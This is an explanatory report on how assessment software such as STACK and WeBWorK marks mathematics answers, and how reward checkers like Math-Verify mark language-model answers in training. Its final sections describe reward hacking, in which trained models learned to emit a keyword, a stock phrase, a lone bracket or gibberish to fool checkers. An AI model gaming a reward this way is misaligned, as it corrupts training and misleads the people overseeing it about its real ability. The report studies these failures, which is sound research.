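The tables of trial pairs cited in earlier sections come from STACK's unit tests, which are small automatic checks that code gives the expected result. STACK's *Unit tests* explains that the developers have set up GitHub, a code-hosting site, to run these checks whenever someone uploads a change. They publish the results for answer tests so that question authors can look up how a test behaves.

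Each row has an expected mark, which is 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and negative where something goes wrong. STACK's table for `AlgEquiv` has two negative values. A −1 means the test failed to run, as with 1/0. A −3, with an exclamation mark beside it, means the test ran but gave a result the developers know to be wrong, as with the cotangent identity. The negative values are labels for readers of the table, and no student receives a negative mark. The developers invite authors to send further cases.

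### Test cases for a question

Even if every answer test works as documented, an author can choose the wrong test or connect a branch to the wrong node. STACK therefore lets authors attach test cases to a question, each consisting of an answer and the score, penalty and notes it should produce. STACK submits the answer as if a student had typed it and compares the outcome with the author's prediction.

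STACK's *Testing, debugging and quality control* asks for at least two test cases per question, the teacher's own answer and a wrong one. A tree that gives every answer full marks would pass the first case. The three answers to the factoring question would make a good set, together with (x − 2)(x − 3) + 1, which should end at the false branch of node 3.

Random numbers make testing harder because a fixed wrong answer might happen to be right in some version of the question. The documentation therefore recommends building a wrong answer from the key, for example by adding 1. But adding 1 to an antiderivative gives another antiderivative, so in that case the author needs an unrelated wrong answer, such as x⁹⁹.

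A known mistake can also produce a correct answer. Suppose the factoring question draws a and b at random and the key is (x − a)(x − b). If b is −a, the key is (x − a)(x + a), and a student who gets both signs wrong types (x + a)(x − a), which is equivalent. The student gets full marks and the mistake can't be detected from the answer, so the question author has to exclude versions where b is −a.

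Another weak test compares the key with itself. It passes even when the key is wrong, so the documentation advises authors to calculate the correct answer a second way.

Before version 4.13.0, STACK compared only the last note with the author's prediction, so it could not distinguish two answers that reached the same node by different routes. An older edition of STACK's documentation called this a limitation. Authors can now list every node on the route. STACK's guidance is to write down the intended route first, because copying the notes that the tree produced only records what the tree does now, even if that is wrong.

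Administrators can run the test cases for a whole site at once, which is useful after an upgrade. When a test fails with a wrong score, the answer reached the tree, so the author should look there for the cause. An empty score means the answer never reached the tree. If this happens on only a few scattered versions, Maxima has often run out of time, whereas a genuine fault makes the same test fail on every version.

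### Reviewing answers and regrading

Students will still type answers that the author didn't foresee. STACK's *Analyze responses* describes a report that counts how often each note occurred and lists what students typed. The notes can't depend on a question's random numbers, so the teacher can count the same route across all versions. For the factoring question, the number of `prt1-3-T` notes equals the number of attempts with the sign error. The answers that end in `prt1-3-F` are worth reading because they include any mistake common enough to deserve its own node. They also include any right answer that `AlgEquiv` wrongly rejected, which the teacher can recognise only by reading it.

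*A Psychometric and Practical Comparison* (Bodnarchuk, Moskvychova and colleagues, 2026) counts the corrections that resulted from such a review. It compares two calculus tests at Igor Sikorsky Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. Both split an integration by parts into seven answer boxes. One matched answers against patterns that teachers had listed, and the other used STACK.

| | Listed patterns | STACK |
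|---|---|---|
| Students | 82 | 89 |
| Patterns or rules for the seven boxes | 44, up from 15 at first | 9 |
| Scores corrected by hand | 25 | 2 |
| Further answers that the software couldn't evaluate | 4 | 1 |

Staff therefore had to step in for about 5 per cent of the answers in the first test and 0.5 per cent in the second, even though they had been adding patterns to the first for several years. The university didn't assign students to the two tests at random, but a difference in ability is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. A more serious limitation is that the review covered only answers that deserved credit and hadn't received it, so it would not have found wrong answers that either test accepted.

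A teacher who finds a fault in a question has to correct the marks of students who have already answered it. STACK's *Fixing broken questions* recommends working on a copy first, because Moodle can't undo a saved change. The teacher can then add nodes to the live question, do a dry-run regrade to see which marks would change, and regrade everyone. If the question can't be fixed, the teacher can enter marks by hand or set the question's weight in the quiz to zero.

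Changes to the random numbers are dangerous. Suppose a question asks for 1/n to three decimal places, with n drawn from 0 to 9. The case n = 0 is impossible, so the author might draw n from 2 to 9 instead. But this could give students who have already answered a different n, and the regrade would compare their old answers with a new key. The documentation's solution is to keep the original draw and add a line that replaces 0 and 1 with 3:

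```
n1:rand(10);
n1:if is(n1<2) then 3 else n1;
```

The other versions stay as they were, though 3 now comes up three times as often as any other number. Students who received the impossible version still need another attempt.

STACK's documentation says it is normally best to fix a live question immediately. *Regrading broken questions*, the guidance for the PrairieLearn assessment system, instead recommends that if many students have already taken an exam, the teacher should leave the fault in place until the exam is over, so that everyone faces the same problem, and then give all students full marks for the question. This doesn't make up for the time some students lost on the broken question.

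## Disputed marks and comparisons with human markers

Before regrading a question, a teacher has to find out whether the student, the question or the software was at fault. Forums, bug trackers and course pages record many such disputes. These records show what goes wrong and who notices it, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because they contain only the marks that somebody challenged.

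### When the mark was right

Aubrey, in *Not Correctly Checking the Function*, asked about a WeBWorK question he had written to show students the value of simplifying before they differentiate. One student's version was

g(t) = 9/√(t⁸) + 2√(t²) − 8t¹⁰.

The student simplified before differentiating, as Aubrey had hoped, but WeBWorK marked her derivative wrong. Aubrey thought her answer was correct and wondered whether the test points had caused the mark. Davide Cervone, the WeBWorK developer, simplified √(t²) to |t|, and WeBWorK accepted his derivative. He asked whether the student had written t instead, which would make the middle term of her derivative 2 for all t, when it should be −2 for negative t.

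Her answer never appears in the thread, so this explanation is likely but not certain. Aubrey concluded that he should have restricted t to positive values or used only odd powers under the root. With an odd power, the key is undefined at negative t, so WeBWorK discards those points. The mark was right for the question as he had set it, but he had overlooked the same thing as the student. Rudd's question about √(5a²) in STACK had the same cause.

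Other marks are correct for what the student typed but not for what they meant. In *Providing Feedback to Students' Assignments*, Sangwin reports on 190 first-year students at the University of Birmingham who had to integrate a fractional power of x. In one version the expected answer was (4/9)x^(9/4), and a student typed `4/9*x^9/4`, which AiM read as x⁹/9. Sangwin counted 16 wrong answers of this kind.

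The American testing organisation ETS has the same problem with mixed fractions. Fife (2017) warns in *The m-rater™ Engine* that ETS's software reads `1 1 1/12` as 11 1/12, although the student may have meant 1 11/12. WebAssign reads f(x) as f times x, so it marks f(x) = x + 1 wrong when the question asks for y = x + 1. A human marker would probably give credit in all these cases. Showing students how the software has read their answer helps with missing brackets and stray spaces, but a student who sees f(x) = x + 1 on the screen has no reason to change it.

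### When the software accepted too much

Wishart (2025), in *Mathematical expression test*, reported that a Numbas question accepted almost any answer that resembled the correct one. The correct answer was an equation in two electric currents, which Numbas tested at random values. Laura Midgley recognised the usual problem with sampling equations, that the correct answer and the student's answer are both false at almost every point, and advised him to write a value generator. She also suggested asking for only one side of the equation. Wishart did this at first, though he wanted students to be free to write the equation in their own way.

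He then wrote a generator, which worked for variables named x and y but not for x1. This time the fault was in Numbas, which rewrites x1 as x_1 before marking but didn't do so in its editor, so it never used the values the generator produced for x1. Christian Lawson-Perfect, who maintains the code, confirmed the bug the next day and corrected both the marking algorithm and the editor.

Elias Eingang described a similar fault on the Moodle forum. STACK's `SubstEquiv` lets students rename variables, and he had told it to keep x fixed. It still accepted A sin z + B cos z when the key was A sin x + B cos x. Sangwin agreed that this was wrong and said the developers had recently fixed it and added a test case.

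Garrett gives a stranger example from WeBWorK in *Answer (in the form of a function) is not graded correctly*. The correct answer was 2/(t²√(8eᵗ − 8e + 1)), but a student who typed 1/√(−t⁴(8eᵗ − 1 − 8e)) was marked correct. The test interval ran from 1 to 5, and the student's expression has no value above about 1.045. Under WeBWorK's documented rules it should have failed, so an unlucky choice of test points is unlikely to explain the result.

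Teachers, not students, reported all of these false acceptances.

### Disputes over form, convention and keys

In many disputes, neither side has made a mathematical error. Nicole the Math Lady, a provider of school mathematics courses, acknowledges in its help page *Why is my student's answer being marked wrong* that its online grading can reject an unsimplified fraction, or a decimal in place of a fraction, when the mathematics is correct. The page suggests reviewing the problem with the student. Maple T.A.'s *Equivalent Responses* warns students that they will lose the mark, by design, if they retype the original expression when a question asks them to reduce it.

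Authors can also ask for a particular form by accident. On the Moodle forum, Benedikt Köhler thought STACK was misinterpreting an answer, but he had chosen `EqualComAss`, which allows only reordering and regrouping. Switching to `AlgEquiv` solved the problem. He hoped there would be no side effects, and Tim Hunt, the Moodle developer, advised him to add test cases to the question.

Partial credit is one way to settle such disputes in advance. *Issues of partial credit in mathematical assessment by computer*, by Beevers, Wild and colleagues, describes Interactive PastPapers, a commercial successor to CALM. If the key is 1/2 and a student types 0.5, the program can give 50 per cent of the marks and ask for a fraction. If the key is √2 and the student types 1.414, it can give 75 per cent and ask for a square root. It is odd that 0.5, which exactly equals its key, earns less than 1.414, which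 is only an approximation, though examiners can change these percentages.

With logarithms, the dispute is usually about absolute values. STACK's integration test follows whichever convention the key uses. In WeBWorK's shared library, the convention varies between problems. A bug report, WeBWorK's *The answer demanded, and the solution displayed, are not the most general*, explains that library problems on the antiderivative of 1/t generally require ln|t| and reject ln t. One problem instead had the key

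(1/10)(ln t − 8.1)¹⁰ + C.

The person who reported the issue proposed replacing ln t with ln|t|. Students who included the absolute value were already getting credit, but students who left it out probably were too.

A Purdue University course page warns students about inconsistencies of this kind in WebAssign. It answers "not always" to the question of whether to use an absolute value in a logarithm. It also says that students should normally solve a differential equation for y, and would have to in a quiz, but that some WebAssign problems require y⁸ on the left-hand side.

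The penalty for a missing constant of integration varies even more. Sangwin's question at Birmingham deducted no marks for the omission. In the Kyiv tests that Bodnarchuk and colleagues compared, the STACK version gave partial credit. STACK's `Int` test rejects such an answer by default. In *Antiderivative does not consider +C correctly*, Balogh (2015) reported a bug in a WeBWorK library problem and rated its severity as major.

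Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In *nitpicky arcsecant issue*, a 2021 discussion among people converting the textbook APEX Calculus to a new format, a contributor conceded that the answer printed at the back of the book was wrong. Whoever wrote it had simplified √(x²) to x, as Aubrey's student apparently did, so a student who handled the sign correctly would have disagreed with the book. The contributor admitted to the same habit and wanted to rewrite the problem rather than add a condition such as x > 4, which they thought would confuse students.

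### Comparing computer marks with human marks

Researchers can learn more from experiments than from complaints, because they choose which answers to check. *Evaluating an Automatically Scorable, Open-Ended Response Type for Measuring Mathematical Reasoning* (Bennett, Steffen and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the largest trials, for a new graduate admissions test at ETS, in which 1,864 people answered questions with mathematical expressions. Bennett and colleagues found automatic scoring about as accurate as scanning multiple-choice answers, and traced all the processing errors to people who had entered their answers improperly. Their abstract does not separate false rejections from false acceptances.

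The ETS software scored each expression as simply right or wrong. Human examiners also give marks for working, and McGuire, Youngson and colleagues, in *Partial Credit in Mathematics Exams*, measured how much difference this makes. In the spring of 2001, 42 pupils at two Scottish schools took half-hour computer tests shortly before their Higher examinations, with questions from the examination board. Each test came in three formats:

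- Pupils entered only the final answer to each question.
- Pupils had to answer a series of steps leading to the final answer.
- Pupils could choose, question by question, whether to see the steps.

The pupils did their rough working in booklets. For the final-answer format, markers used the booklets to add the partial credit that a paper examination would have given. This table compares the resulting marks, out of 20 or 21, with the computer's marks in each format:

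| Computer format | Who was compared | Mean mark with working credited, minus computer mark | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 31 pupils, marked both ways | 4.7 | Below 0.00005 |
| Optional steps | 19 matched pairs of pupils | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| Compulsory steps | 25 matched pairs of pupils | −0.6 | 0.51 |

The mean mark was 3.8 when the computer marked only final answers and 8.5 with credit for working, so the computer had withheld more than half of the marks. It could have judged every final answer correctly and still produced this gap, so the gap doesn't show that its answer tests were inaccurate. The only direct evidence of errors is that, in "one or two" steps, the software didn't recognise correct alternatives that pupils gave. The researchers corrected those marks.

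Splitting questions into steps removed most of the gap, but the study was too small to show that the two kinds of marking are equivalent. For optional steps, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 3.8 marks, and the upper end is nearly a fifth of the test. The steps also show pupils how to tackle the question, which they would have to work out for themselves in a paper examination. A pupil who made an early mistake but then used the right method could lose marks on every later step, because the software did not carry the error forward. The conference abstract *Blended marking for Mathematics* still reported in 2018 that both instructors and students were reluctant to adopt Maple T.A.'s all-or-nothing marking.

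Another approach is to estimate partial credit from the final answer alone. *Can Automated Scoring Surpass Hand Grading of Students' Constructed Responses* (Livne, Livne and Wight, 2007) describes a University of Utah program that does this. It gives about 30 points out of 100 if the answer is numerically equivalent to the key, and up to 70 for the proportion of the answer's parts that match the key's parse tree. Three mathematicians independently marked 207 real student answers on the same scale, and the correlation between their marks and the program's was 0.91.

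The program's marks typically differed from the teachers' average by 10.6 points. The teachers also differed among themselves, with an average standard deviation of 9.9 points. In one question, students had to find the line through a given point perpendicular to another line. One student used the right point but gave the parallel line's slope. The teachers awarded 70, 67 and 50, and the program awarded 55. Livne and colleagues chose the program's weights to fit these 207 answers, which makes its marks look closer to the teachers' than they would be on new answers, though probably not by much, because there were so few weights to adjust.

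A study like this measures agreement on partial credit more than the accuracy of an answer test. The proportion of matching parts explained 77 per cent of the variation in the teachers' marks, and whether the answer was right explained only another 6 per cent. A correlation also doesn't show whether the program's errors made marks too high or too low.

In *Running an Online Mathematics Examination with STACK*, Sangwin reports on a large first-year linear algebra course at the University of Edinburgh. In 2019–20, marking 650 paper scripts took 35 working days. Two years later, STACK marked a whole examination for 814 students, and staff spent only two days checking the results and giving partial credit for unanticipated answers. The course had first tried STACK in a practice examination, where the results were broadly comparable with those on paper. No students complained of inaccurate or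 unfair marking, but they had little reason to, since the practice marks didn't count.

Sangwin also describes how, in the 2020 examination, STACK checked whether students had found the correct eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix, while human markers decided only whether the students knew the method. The markers no longer had to follow arithmetic slips through the rest of a calculation.

The 2026 comparison in Kyiv gives the clearest counts of false rejections. Staff corrected about ten times as many scores in the pattern-matching test as in the STACK test. Bodnarchuk and colleagues also found that the STACK test was more internally consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on the parts of a test correlate, was 0.69 for STACK and 0.49 for the other test. The researchers calculated alpha after correcting the scores by hand, so the marking errors they found can't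 explain the gap. It may reflect differences between the two groups of students or between the rules for partial credit. The researchers suggest comparing the raw and corrected scores in future work.

### The missing figure for false acceptances

None of these studies reports how often the software marked wrong answers as correct. McGuire and colleagues read the pupils' rough working to find extra credit. Staff in Kyiv looked for credit that the software had wrongly withheld, and staff in Edinburgh added partial credit, which could only raise marks. In Sangwin's earlier study at Birmingham, the researchers set AiM to list only answers that didn't get full marks, so any wrong answer that AiM accepted would not have been listed.

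Routine monitoring can also miss questions that accept wrong answers. The University of Ottawa's *Möbius* help page tells students that staff regularly check the statistics for each question, because a question with a bug would have a "horribly low success rate". That is true if the bug rejects right answers. But a question that accepts wrong ones, as Wishart's did, will have an unusually high success rate and look easy.

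To measure false acceptances, researchers would need to have people mark a random sample of accepted answers without seeing the computer's mark. Livne and colleagues came close by having teachers mark all 207 answers, whatever mark the program had given. They could have counted the answers that the program judged equivalent to the key and the teachers did not, but they reported correlations and average differences instead. *Free-form student input*, an online research agenda for computer assessment, still lists comparison with human marking as work that could help answer an open question.

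Sangwin measured a related problem at Birmingham. Students had to give a quadratic with two given roots and then find its gradient halfway between them, which is always 0. A questionnaire asked how they had worked it out. Most had differentiated, but 6 per cent replied that a line such as x = 2 is vertical and so has zero gradient. Because their answer was right, neither an answer test nor a human marker who saw only the answer could have caught the mistake.

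### How students respond to the software

The Birmingham students could try again after a wrong answer, for a small penalty. On the first part of the quadratic question, 80 per cent of 177 responses were right at the first attempt and another 14 per cent at the second, so the chance to retry mostly worked as intended. On the gradient question, the figures were 71 and 13 per cent. But 6 per cent of students either made ten wrong attempts or never got the answer, which was 0 for every student. So many attempts suggest guessing, though the data don't confirm it.

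Other courses let students retry without penalty. Some Möbius assignments at Ottawa have a "How did I do?" button that tells students whether an answer is correct. Some assignments set no limit on its use, and the university encourages students to press it. Students can use the button to find their own mistakes, but they can also try one way of writing an answer after another until the software accepts it.

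Students have reason to experiment with the format of their answers. Fitzpatrick's *Odd floating point error?* describes a student who emailed because WeBWorK had rejected the correct answer (1/6)e^(x⁶). When staff entered e^(x⁶)/6 instead, WeBWorK accepted it and added that it was equivalent to the previous answer. The likely cause was the size of the function's values at the test points, but to a student the mark would seem to depend on how the fraction was written.

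A student who doesn't know why an answer failed may also ask strangers. The Physics Forums discussion of the integral of e^(6x)/(e^(6x) + 6) began when a homework system rejected a student's solution. People suggested adding an absolute value, writing ln instead of log, changing the symbol for the constant, and putting in multiplication signs. Someone pointed out that the absolute value makes no difference, because e^(6x) + 6 is always positive. The participants never agreed on what was wrong. Most of the advice was about what the software might accept, and little of it would have taught the student any calculus.

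It is harder to establish how often students dispute marks and how much a wrong mark damages their trust. In 1999 Beevers and colleagues reported that some students were anxious about whether computer results reflected what they knew. The students worried that the software would misread their typing or reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Ottawa's help page has an entry for students who are sure that they are right and Möbius is wrong. It lists eight things to check, including the variable's name and the number of decimal places, before mentioning that a question might have a bug. That order is probably sensible, since most complaints are likely to come from mistaken students, but it also discourages the few who have found a real fault.

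Students may not even recognise a false rejection. Tonisson (2013), in *Students' Comparison of Their Trigonometric Answers with the Answers of a Computer Algebra System*, had pairs of first-year students solve trigonometric equations by hand and then with software. They had to decide whether the two answers were equivalent, having heard beforehand that the computer could be wrong. He chose equations for which the software would write the solutions in an unfamiliar way:

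| Equation | How the software's answer looked different | Pairs who judged the match correctly |
|---|---|---|
| sin(4x + 2) = √3/2 | Two series of solutions instead of one formula with (−1)ⁿ | 7 of 17 |
| tan³x = tan x | A few particular solutions instead of a general formula | 11 of 14 |
| cos(x − π/6) = 0.5 | An unfamiliar symbol, `%z6`, for an arbitrary whole number | 10 of 16 |

Overall, the pairs judged correctly in 28 of 47 cases (60 per cent). The course was a review of school mathematics from which the stronger students had been excused, so other classes might do better. On the sine equation, 11 pairs had an answer equivalent to the software's, but only four recognised this and five decided the answers were different. If an assessment system had wrongly rejected those five answers and then displayed its key, the students would probably have believed it and not complained. Complaints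 may therefore undercount false rejections as well as false acceptances.

The opposite mistake was also common. Of the six pairs whose answer to the sine equation was not equivalent to the software's, three thought it was. But the comparison sometimes helped. One pair solving tan³x = tan x had left out the solutions −π/4 + nπ, noticed from the software's list that something was missing, and corrected their answer.

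## How reward checkers for language models compare answers

A reward checker does the same job as an answer test, but no student is there to dispute its marks. If a model in training attempts each of 5,000 questions eight times per pass, over 12 passes, the checker marks 480,000 answers. Training makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely, so the checker's marks also affect what the model writes later.

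### From a written solution to a reward

The model writes out a full solution and puts its final answer in a box, using a command in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. Most checkers then take four steps:

1. They extract the text in the box and ignore the rest of the solution.
2. They normalise the text, for example by removing spaces, dollar signs and units.
3. They compare it with the key as a string. If the strings differ, they convert both to expressions and compare them symbolically or numerically.
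4. They return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

*Learning to Correct* (2026) uses this pipeline for mathematics questions. For mazes, which can have many right answers, it uses a property check instead. The program simulates the model's moves and rewards any route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall.

The size of the reward varies. In *CWM* (2025), which describes a code-generation model from Meta, a wrong answer earns −1, and so does a right answer if the solution contains two boxes. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) checks correctness with SymPy, a computer algebra system written in Python, and adds 0.1 if the answer is boxed. One scheme in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives 2 for a match, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer that is missing or that the program can't parse. STACK, by contrast, does not penalize students for answers it can't parse.

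In a common training algorithm called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right. If the checker marks them all correctly, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If it rejects one of the right answers, that answer gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. If it rejects both, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The algorithm has no information about which answers are right except the checker's marks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

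### Math-Verify and its answer tests

Math-Verify is a widely used open checker from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library uses it if the user has installed it. *MathRubric*, part of a training library from the company Prime Intellect, also uses it, with a default time limit of five seconds per answer.

In February 2025, Hugging Face re-marked all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard with the answer checker Math-Verify. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score on hard mathematics questions rose by 4.66 points. The old checker required each solution to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a box instead, and their scores almost tripled after the re-marking. The old checker also rejected 0.333333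 when the expected answer was 1/3, and k = 1 when the expected answer was 1.

PyPI, the index of Python packages, dates version 0.9.0 of Math-Verify to January 2026. The project's 2025 README, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, lists the comparisons it makes, most of which have a counterpart in assessment software:

| Comparison in Math-Verify | Example of a match | Nearest answer test |
|---|---|---|
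| Same text after normalisation | Identical strings | STACK's string tests |
| Same structure apart from order | a + b and b + a | `EqualComAss` |
| Numbers equal to a set precision | 0.333333 and 1/3 | STACK's numerical tests |
| Difference simplifies to zero | (x − 1)(x + 1) and x² − 1 | `AlgEquiv`, or Möbius code with `simplify` |
| Same inequality turned round | a ≤ b and b ≥ a | `AlgEquiv` |
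| Sets and matrices, element by element | {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4} | `AlgEquiv` |

In STACK, a question author chooses a strict test to reject answers that a looser one would accept. Math-Verify runs stricter comparisons first and looser ones afterwards, and a match at any stage gives the same result, so the strict comparisons save time but don't make the marking stricter.

Math-Verify's README lists no general test of algebraic form, so a model asked to factor x² − 1 can return it unchanged and pass. It also lists no way to check whether an answer has a required property, which rules out questions with many right answers. For expressions with variables, the README describes simplification but not evaluation at random points. Math-Verify also turns 10 cm into 10, so it would presumably accept 10 kg when the correct answer is 10 cm.

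Hugging Face designed Math-Verify to reject the inequality 1 < x < 2 when the key is the interval (1, 2), although the two describe the same numbers. Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could learn to collect the reward by copying it out. The checker does accept the match when the key is the inequality and the answer is the interval.

A few other checkers test the form of an answer in limited ways. When the key is a whole number, cobi-inc's *math grader* accepts only a whole number and doesn't simplify the answer first, so a model can't answer an arithmetic question by repeating the expression it was asked to evaluate. The grader also requires fractions in lowest terms.

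Hugging Face recommends stricter settings for training than for measuring a model's ability. For training, it advises against repairing malformed LaTeX, such as a fraction command without its brackets, so that the model learns to write valid expressions. With those settings, a model can lose the reward for a mathematically correct answer because its LaTeX is malformed.

The README supports its claim of accuracy with a comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems. Math-Verify's marking gives a score of 0.1328, while two other checkers give 0.1288 and 0.0802. But a higher score is evidence of accuracy only if the extra answers the checker accepts are correct, because a checker that accepted every answer would give a score of 1.

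### How often rule-based checkers reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which first circulated as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets and collected 8,000 model answers. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o labelled every answer as right or wrong, whether or not a checker had accepted it. Two people also labelled a sample of 1,000, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The studies of students' marks in the previous section did not publish comparable figures for false acceptances.

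In a test of three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, more than 99 per cent of the answers that each one accepted were right. But on average the checkers accepted only 86 per cent of the right answers. That share fell to 78 per cent on the hardest of the four training sets, and below 60 per cent on questions from general science. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, because the stronger models solved harder questions whose answers were more complicated to compare.

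Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only rejected answers. They generated four answers to each question in a collection of over 250,000 questions and kept about 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Two language models re-marked these, and an answer counted as right only if both models accepted it. By that standard, 38.5 per cent of the rejections were mistakes. The researchers checked 200 of the newly accepted answers by hand and found one error.

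This figure is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all answers. It is compatible with the much lower figure from Huang and colleagues. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the checker rejects 14 per cent of the right answers, it rejects 112 right answers and all 200 wrong ones, so 36 per cent of its rejections are mistakes.

The most common cause in Xu and colleagues' study was ordinary language in the answer or the key. The next most common were formatting, such as missing spaces, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

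Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, removed the need for anyone to judge the answers. Xin took 4,990 keys and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. Four checkers gave very different results:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |
| String, then numerical, then SymPy comparison | 87.3% |
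| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

The string normaliser scores best largely because about half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. It rejected 35 per cent of the rewritten square roots, while Math-Verify reading LaTeX rejected 0.2 per cent. But spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of Math-Verify's failures in that setting. Adding a full stop after an expression could make it reject an answer it had accepted, even though its README lists spaces and dots among the things it tidies. Real answers don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so the table shows where each checker is weak but not how often it fails in training.

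The second checker never rejected an equivalent answer that it could process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7 per cent of the rewrites. STACK would record these cases as "fail" rather than "false". If the training code gives them a reward of 0, the model gets the same signal as for a wrong answer.

The same checker also accepted wrong answers. It allows a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin tested 1,287 keys with answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all the answers for keys below 10,000 and accepted all those for keys of 10,000 or more. Dugger had warned WeBWorK authors about relative tolerance for the same reason. The same tolerance appears in a grader that programmers have passed from project to project. The copy that hjkim00 posted on Hugging Face credits the original MATH grader and four other sources.

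Errors become more frequent when answers are not simple numbers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers are equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They found 168 cases in which Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI model, disagreed. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94 per cent of them. This is strong evidence for preferring o3 on such questions, but it doesn't give either checker's error rate, because the sample excludes every case where the two agreed.

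False rejections can also corrupt research on training data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's rejected answers as its wrong keys. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4 per cent of these answers were right, and had been rejected because the original key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

### What false rejections do to training

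Xu and colleagues tracked the checker's errors through training. On average, it wrongly rejected about 20 per cent of the answers at each step. Early in training, it marked every answer wrong for half of the questions, although the model had no right answer for only 35 per cent of all questions. The model could have learned from the remaining 15 per cent but got no signal from them.

Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that re-examines only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. It adds about 6 per cent to training time. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 54.5. Nearly all the gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers had built from answers that are hard to check. The score on that benchmark rose from 58.6 to 68.7, while the average of the other three went from 49.5 to 49.7.

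However, Prime Verifier also marked those other three benchmarks, so any right answers in forms it can't recognise still counted as wrong, and the results may understate the benefit there. The researchers had chosen training questions that were prone to false rejections, so the results probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary training set.

Huang and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, adding a small language model to Math-Verify as a second marker. The average score over six benchmarks was 57.3, against 55.0 with Math-Verify alone, but training took 25.7 per cent longer. On general science questions, where Math-Verify accepted only 47 per cent of right answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

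A model can also adapt to a checker that rejects a particular kind of answer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. Students who retype an answer until Möbius accepts it do something similar.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a version of Qwen. These models can respond to training in unusual ways. Random rewards improved one Qwen model's score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. This doesn't explain the differences in Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, which compared checkers on the same model, but other models might benefit more or less.

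### How model-based checkers accept wrong answers

A language model can recognise that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same, which a rule-based checker may not. It can also accept answers that no rule would. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the two kinds of checker marked the same benchmark:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% |
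| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

The reward model AceMath-7B-RM was an exception, accepting only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejecting 39 per cent of right ones.

If errors occur at random, a short calculation gives their effect. Let p be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and q the chance that it rejects a right one. On average, a right answer earns 1 − q and a wrong one earns p, so the advantage of being right is

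J = 1 − p − q.

For the checkers in the table, J is about 0.90 and 0.50. In theory, a model learns more slowly as J approaches zero, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Training can still work with a lot of random error. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which made J 0.2, and the model still reached 72.0 per cent on its benchmark, against 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But the formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, and in a programming experiment with J fixed at 0.3, false acceptances did slightly more harm than false rejections.

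A checker's errors are much more harmful when the model can cause them. In a controlled test on arithmetic, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". The model's success rate fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent, because writing the word was easier than solving the problem. In another case, a language model did the marking, and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

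Huang and colleagues observed this in a realistic training run. They trained a small language model to check answers, which made it more accurate on their test set. While training another model, they used this checker to re-examine answers that Math-Verify rejected. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model being trained had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or long stretches of meaningless text. The best version from that run, saved before the collapse, averaged 55.6 on the benchmarks, barely above the 55.0 from training with Math-Verify alone.

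The researchers then tested 13 such tricks on a range of checkers. One trick fooled a small Qwen mathematics model in 77.9 per cent of cases. Larger models were generally harder to fool. xVerify's models, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, were the most resistant. None of the main tricks fooled them in more than about 1 per cent of cases. In a training run with the larger xVerify model, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment.

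A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to its value in training. The small model that Huang and colleagues used as a checker, without training it for that task, was also easy to fool. But the model being trained never learned to fool it, though a stronger one might have, and training with the small model's rewards gave the best average result in their main comparison.

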